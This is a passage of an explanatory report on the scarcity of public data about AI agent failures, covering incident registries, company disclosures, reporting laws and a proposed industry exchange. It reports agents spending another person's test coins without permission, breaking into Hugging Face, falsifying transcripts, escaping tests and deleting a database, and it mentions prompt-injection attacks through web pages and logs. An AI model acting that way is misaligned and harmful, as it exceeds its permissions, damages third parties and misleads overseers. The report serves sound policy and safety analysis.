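| "$45 million cascade", 2026 | Manipulated prices, according to Noda | Unverified | Blog claim with no named protocol, transaction or victim | Claimed but unsupported |
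| Step Finance, January 2026 | Compromised executives' devices | About $40 million, of which $4.7 million was recovered | Company statement, consistent with the blockchain record | None; no evidence of an AI cause |
| OpenAI's test wallet, June 2026 | A model spent another person's test coins without permission | Coins of little real-world value | OpenAI's internal logs | None reported |
| Fake trading agent, April to June 2026 | Malware stole wallet passwords | Unknown | HP's analysis of the malware | None; there was no agent |

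## Why public incident data are scarce

Reconstructing even the best-known crypto losses takes public ledgers, company statements and some guesswork. Researchers' catalogues of such cases now hold hundreds of entries about agents. But they contain only what somebody chose to publish, and companies and wallet owners have little reason to publicise their failures.

### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

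*The Agent Incident Registry* covers events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The search covered 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records, each backed by a source and a word-for-word quotation. Of these, 184 (38 per cent) involve realised harm.

That share is a poor guide to how dangerous agents are, because it depends mostly on how the events became public.

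| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside the laboratory | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same rate of harm, the share of all records involving realised harm would have fallen to 24 per cent (189 of 772) without agents being any safer.

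A few prolific publishers can have the same effect. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involve realised harm. One independent research website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involve realised harm. Excluding that website's records raises the share involving realised harm to 31 per cent, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

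Comparisons within the registry are also unreliable because the proportion of disclosures and demonstrations differs between groups. Among the same 336 records, these account for 76 of the 83 about assistants and 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the assistant records and 54 per cent of the autonomous-system records, but this gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous. When the curators repeated the comparison on the full catalogue and gave each group the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for autonomous systems.

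The curators use 12 labels for where an attack or failure can occur. One is for multi-agent systems, but the paper's text gives no count for it. Even a count would not show how often interaction causes harm, because the label records only that a multi-agent system was involved. Another label covers cascading failures, which can spread "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet", so it would apply to a fault that spreads between sessions of a single agent as well as to one that spreads between agents.

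The records also lack details an investigator would want. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how any safeguard performed. The curators could not establish how much tool access the agent had in any record, and they found too little information on financial losses to analyse it.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the catalogue's website, warns that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". Enkrypt AI owns the registry, and the paper acknowledges that its researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which gives them an interest in a long list of failures. However, they do not count EchoLeak as realised harm, and they warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. They planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they completed the dataset.

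### Databases built from news reports

Other databases cover AI in general, and they have few agent incidents in common. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. The AI Incident Database had 16 incidents with "agent" in the title, and AIAAIC had 20. Six appeared in both, or 20 per cent of the 30 different incidents.

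Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If the cases in each database were an independent random sample, the total number of such incidents would be about 16 × 20 / 6 = 53, and 23 would be missing from both. But both databases link their entries to media reports, so a widely reported case is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither. The true total is therefore probably higher than 53, but we cannot tell from the overlap how much higher.

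From 3,754 entries in the two databases, Wang and colleagues selected 695 incidents in which an agent failed people who used or encountered it. They define "agent" broadly, and their examples include a journalist's long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. They also checked a random sample of 280 entries their search had skipped and found 23 more relevant incidents. At that rate, the skipped entries contain about 230 relevant incidents.

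The 695 cases are therefore not a count of failures by agents that can spend money or change files. They are even less useful for studying interaction between agents, because they include only failures that arose between an agent and a person.

News reports also seldom give consistent details about whether an agent needed approval, whether it ran in the background or how much it could do, so the researchers could sort the cases into only two broad levels of autonomy. Reporters are probably less likely to cover an agent that pays the wrong supplier than one that gives a fortune to a stranger, even if the first kind of failure is more common.

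### Companies seldom report on themselves

Developers could fill some of these gaps, but they publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used general-purpose agents, a group that excludes specialised products such as trading bots. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, including test results, safeguards and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for businesses had the largest share of missing entries, at 66 per cent.

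The paper lists known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. A University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, puts the number at five. The release also reports 198 empty entries across the whole index, while the paper reports 227, so the paper and the release probably describe different versions of the data.

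Whichever number is used, an agent missing from the list is not necessarily safer. Perplexity's Comet browser is listed because security researchers found ways to attack it with text on web pages. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet from Perplexity. If nobody had examined the browser, it might have appeared to have a clean record. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four developers made substantive comments.

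Companies listed in the United States have to tell investors about their main risks, so failures could also appear in their filings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked this for 1,901 AI incidents from three public databases. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in company filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked a sample of the results. They then looked for each incident's type of risk in the company's filings before the incident and in its next regular report.

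In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. This share depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It falls to 42 per cent with seven broad types instead of 24, and to 26 per cent if any warning about harm from AI counts.

A company may warn of a type of risk without reporting an incident of that type. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, mentions "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as something that could happen. Companies had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, a category that includes errors and attacks and so covers most agent failures. But they reported fewer than 2 per cent of all the incidents themselves, and only 1 per cent of incidents led to new wording about the event in the company's next report.

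These figures cover all kinds of AI, and most of the incidents probably did not involve agents. They still suggest that companies warn investors in their filings that agents can fail, but rarely disclose actual failures.

### Reputation and legal risk

Companies probably keep some incidents private to protect their reputations, but this is hard to prove because they rarely explain why they did not publish something. Many may instead have decided that a small failure did not matter to investors, which is the test for disclosure under US securities law.

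The evaluation organisation METR provides more direct evidence that publicity discourages openness. When it investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in 2026, its staff worried that a critical report might deter developers from inviting outside researchers again. They acknowledge that this worry affected their judgement about what to write and redact, though they stand by their conclusions.

Researchers outside a company also have reasons not to report flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that independent testers lack legal protection and often have nowhere suitable to send their findings, so many report nothing or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a central office to pass such reports on to every affected company. However, 18 of the 30 agents in the index did have a programme for receiving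 vulnerability reports or paying for them.

### Failures that did no harm

Harmless failures often appear to go unreported. Of the registry's 202 attacks outside the laboratory and failures with no attacker, only 23 caused no realised harm. In most activities, near misses are more common than accidents, so people probably seldom publicise an agent's mistake if they catch it in time.

Such mistakes would be useful to know about because the next one might cause harm, but they are easy to miss. OpenAI learned that its model had spent a stranger's test coins only because it audited old runs, and a small company that did no audit might never have found out.

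The list of known attacks may also be short because few have been attempted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers strongly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. Companies also seldom connect their agents closely, so failures of interaction between them may be rare for now. Public data cannot separate these explanations, because neither unattempted nor unreported attacks appear in the catalogues.

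### Private logs and unclear causes

When something does go wrong, the evidence is usually in private logs. Pustozerova and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. The list includes:

- the messages between the agent and its user, and the model's written reasoning
- everything the agent read or changed in its memory, and where outside data came from
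- the tools it could use, the tools it did use, and the identity behind each use
- how much independence it was supposed to have, and how much it had in practice
- which agents were connected, what they sent each other and who started the task

Many products do not make it easy to find out what an agent did. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 10 provided detailed records of their actions, while 12 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

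Companies can also delete logs too soon. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs but does not specify that they must record tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. If an attacker plants a false supplier address in an agent's memory in January and the agent pays it in August, the company may by then have deleted the only record of where the address came from.

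Finding the cause of an incident is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each company may have only part of the evidence. Their clocks may also disagree, making it hard to tell which agent acted first. The cause could be the person who started the task, the data, a malicious tool, another agent or a communication fault. Every component may also have worked as designed and the failure arisen only from their combination, in which case no supplier has a bug to report. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can fall outside any one organisation's controls.

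Incidents with unclear causes are likely to be recorded under more familiar categories. A company tricked by the false invoice described earlier would probably record the loss as invoice fraud. Its bank and insurer might never learn that three agents had passed the request along.

### What one investigation required

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers examined what the agents had done, and gives an idea of how much access a full account of an incident requires.

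The researchers planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It supplied the last large set of transcripts only after the researchers pointed out gaps in an earlier draft. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. That analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

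Some basic facts became clear only late in the work. The researchers first thought a term in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, and learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had helped organise the others.

The agents had falsified small passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR assessed. Even with complete logs, an investigator who took every entry at face value would have got some details wrong.

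The published account is also less detailed than the private one. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned fixes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, which would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

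This incident was unusually large, and most failures would take less work to investigate. But the computing credits alone were worth nearly four times what AIXBT lost, so nobody is likely to investigate an ordinary trading bot this thoroughly.

### Who has to report what

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but none is specific to agent failures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, and the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. US securities rules, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial companies, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also impose reporting duties.

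| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's emergency services office |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State |
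| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National authorities |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident matters | The public |
| DORA | EU financial companies, including licensed crypto firms | Major IT incidents | First notice within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovery | Financial supervisors |
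| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | Data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authorities |

Only the US securities rules automatically make a report public. Allmendinger and colleagues note that reports under the EU AI Act go to the authorities. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymised summary each year. More reporting under these laws may therefore help regulators without adding much to public catalogues.

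SB 53 also sets a high threshold. Its critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The RAISE Act uses the same $1 billion figure.

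Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupt critical infrastructure, or breach laws that protect fundamental rights. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty depends on harm, so an attacker could take over an agent without triggering the duty. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The reporting duty may have little practical effect before then.

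Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty covers incidents involving the model, so it would not normally apply to a trading bot owner who pays for access to that model.

### A trading loss and an office failure

If a privately owned trading bot misreads its balance and gives away tokens worth $250,000, as Lobstar Wilde reportedly did, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duty on the owner, because the owner has not developed a frontier model. The model's developer would not have to report the incident either, because nobody was hurt and the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. The EU AI Act covers serious harm to property, but it does not list trading as a high-risk use. The other rules do not apply, because the owner is neither a listed company nor a financial firm, and no personal data leaked.

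If a licensed crypto firm in the EU ran the bot for its customers, however, it would have to report a major IT incident under DORA, and its supervisor would consider factors such as the number of customers affected and the cost. A listed US company would have to disclose a cyberattack on its trading agent if the loss was large enough to matter to investors. Bad trades by an agent would probably not have to be reported under either set of rules, because a poor investment decision is not a security failure.

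Even the unverified $45 million cascade would have been less than 5 per cent of the property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The California and New York laws were not designed to produce data on crypto agents and would have to change completely to do so.

An office agent's failure is more likely to trigger a duty to report, mainly when it involves personal data. If a ServiceNow agent copied an employee's medical details into a ticket that an outsider could read, an EU company would normally have to report the breach under the GDPR. The GDPR also covers accidental loss, so a database deletion like the one at Replit could count. Recovering the data quickly would reduce the risk to the people whose data was lost and might remove the duty to report.

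The GDPR does not specifically require a company reporting a personal data breach to state that an AI agent caused it. The data protection authority might learn that an employee's details had leaked but not that one agent had got another to copy them. It could therefore have many breaches caused by agents on file without being able to count them.

The $8,000 invoice fraud would probably fall outside all six rules, because the loss is small and might not involve a reportable leak of personal data. An agent that unlawfully rejected job applicants because of their ethnicity could trigger the EU AI Act's reporting duty, since hiring is a high-risk use and the Act counts breaches of fundamental rights. Under these laws, a system's purpose matters more than how many agents it contains.

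### The proposed SAFE exchange

A voluntary scheme could cover failures that the laws miss. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies often investigate AI security incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and publish advice and tests.

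According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an AI system that breaks into another organisation's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report some near misses and preserve the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. A company would still have to report an incident if its explanation was that the agent had treated a real system as a simulation.

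The draft sets the following deadlines:

1. Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible data exposure.
2. They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow it.
4. They report on their repairs within 90 days.

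The third step would improve public data the most, but the exceptions are so broad that a cautious lawyer could invoke them in almost every case.

The draft would cover some cases that the laws miss. A member whose model used a stranger's test wallet would probably have to report it, even though the coins had no cash value. But an agent that gives away its owner's tokens or deletes a database it was allowed to use has not broken into anything. Unless SAFE treats these as near misses, it would leave out many of the failures with no attacker, which account for 87 of the registry's 184 cases of realised harm.

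SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots who report to NASA receive some protection from penalties, but SAFE offers companies no formal safe harbour, so a report might later help a regulator or someone suing the company. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares an agent's harness, the software that carries out its actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is useful for a single agent, but investigating a failure between companies might require several recorders whose owners do not want to share them.

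Julien Soriano of Nvidia, which helped draft the SAFE proposal, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. A better test of their willingness is whether they file reports that embarrass them. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the draft, although their models had recently escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. In September 2026, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, not a working scheme.

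Even a successful exchange would not show how often agents fail. NASA warns that its voluntary reports cannot be used to estimate the total number of aviation incidents or a reliable trend, and the same would be true of SAFE. Calculating a failure rate would also require companies to report how much they use agents, and those totals would need checking, since payment counts on public blockchains have been inflated.

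A common format would at least make reports easier to compare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether near misses count. The OECD has drafted a common framework, and two standards bodies are considering building on it. But *Safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that the framework lacks information needed to handle cyberattacks. If so, a catalogue based on it could record damage correctly without helping anyone prevent further attacks.

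### Reports that expose secrets

The evidence that makes an incident report useful, such as an agent's logs, may contain customers' messages, business plans and working passwords. SAFE would ask members to preserve much of this material, so anyone who stole it could gain access to the systems it describes.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe how attackers could exploit the reporting process. Someone might attack a company that is legally required to report, purely to force confidential information into the report. An attacker who knows what a reporting scheme records could design an attack that leaves no trace in those records. If an agent helps to write or analyse reports, an attacker could manipulate it by placing malicious text in the logs.

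Publishing only totals reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose an exchange announces that it received five reports of stolen credentials from payment companies last month. A competitor that filed four false ones would know that the fifth was real, and might work out who sent it. The exchange could verify who files reports, add small random errors to its totals, or publish only broad categories that contain many cases.

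Each of these protections makes the data less useful for research. A broad category such as "AI security incident at a financial company" would protect the company, but nobody could tell from it whether one agent had failed or several had misled each other. An exchange would have to hide rare cases first because they are the easiest to identify, and failures caused by interaction between agents appear to be among the rarest on record.

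Pustozerova and colleagues recommend separating the evidence a company keeps from the details it discloses. A court or technical investigator might see the full logs, while the public would see a short description in standard categories. They point to EU aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes. Unlike airlines under that law, most owners of AI agents can still choose whether to report.
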